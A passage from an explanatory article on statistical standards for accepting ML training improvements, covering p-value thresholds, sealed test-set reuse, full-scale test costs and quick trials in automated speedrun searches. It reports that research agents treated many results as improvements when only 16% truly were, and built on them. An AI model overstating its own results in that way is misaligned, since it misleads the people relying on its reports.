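Anthropic's production attempt in April fits none of the rows on the target setting, because the researchers reported neither a positive control nor a test of the new code on the old models.

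### What strict rules cost

A stricter threshold rejects more real improvements. Suppose one candidate in 20 is a real improvement, and each test has enough runs to detect it 80% of the time at p < 0.05 (one-sided). Changing only the threshold gives these results.

| Threshold | Real improvements accepted | Share of accepted changes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| p < 0.25 | 97% | 17% |
| p < 0.05 | 80% | 46% |
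| p < 0.01 | 56% | 75% |

About 62% more runs would bring the strictest test back to 80%, and 81% of the changes it accepted would then be real. Competitions sometimes accept weaker evidence. *Update Parameter Golf leaderboard*, an open proposal by project collaborator cocohearts, lists a chain of six records accepted at p < 0.25, far looser than the published rule. That may be reasonable near the end of a contest, when the remaining gains are tiny and each extra run costs money. It is riskier in an automated search, where later experiments build on whatever the agent accepts. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined 310 experiments from agents' speedrun attempts. Of the results that the agents took for improvements, only 16% truly beat the best so far in that run, but the agents built on 91% of the results they took for improvements.

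For small gains, such as the 0.4-point changes that the Ladder can hide, testing several changes together helps. The team could then claim a gain for the combination without knowing which parts work.

Sealed test sets become less reliable with reuse, but slowly if the team learns only whether each method passed. Bertran and colleagues' argument for one-bit feedback implies that any of 512 sequences of passes and failures could have led to the tenth method tested on a set. With 10,000 items, this widens the bound on the error in a method's score from 1.4 percentage points for the first method to 2.2 for the tenth. Releasing full scores would make the set unreliable much faster. New models and newly collected data are the best replacements for an overused set.

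The cost of full-scale tests is a more serious problem. Lourie and colleagues calculate that three runs at a billion parameters take as much compute as about 3,000 runs at 34 million. If a test costs $300,000 and a working method would save $1 million, the test is worth running only if the method has more than a 30% chance of working. Cheaper tests on several models can give an estimate of that chance.

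The speedrun gives some reason to hope that improvements carry over to moderately larger models. Jordan and colleagues applied an early version of its recipe to a model of 1.5 billion parameters, which matched GPT-2's benchmark performance for $233, compared with $576 for the original code. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* finds similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, with slightly larger ones on the small model. But both comparisons stay within one family of code, and Jordan expects some of the tricks not to scale. He also points out that nobody can fully refute the claim that a method won't work "at scale", because there is always a larger model. The fourth grade therefore refers to a particular target.

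Many ideas need only a small trial. The team behind the May speedrun record first ran each idea once, which eliminated about a third of them, and gave most of the rest eight runs. One run was enough to reject the worst ideas. Halving the width of one layer, for example, raised the loss by 0.04, nearly 30 times the standard deviation between runs. But detecting an improvement of 0.001 would take about 31 runs each of the new code and the old.

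A quick trial is a poor basis for rejecting an idea that nearly works. Prime Intellect's agents sometimes tried a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate, and one stopped runs before the learning rate had finished falling, when a method might still have caught up. The company suspects that the agents were wrong to drop some of these ideas. Agents should log such ideas as untested so that a later search can try them again.

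Changes accepted after low-compute trials also need to be retested periodically. Prime Intellect had its agents remove the components of their best recipes one at a time, and in the last round some turned out to be harmful. Removing them and retuning some settings improved the record by about 20 steps, a third of the final lead over the human baseline. All the pruning took about 5% of the runs.
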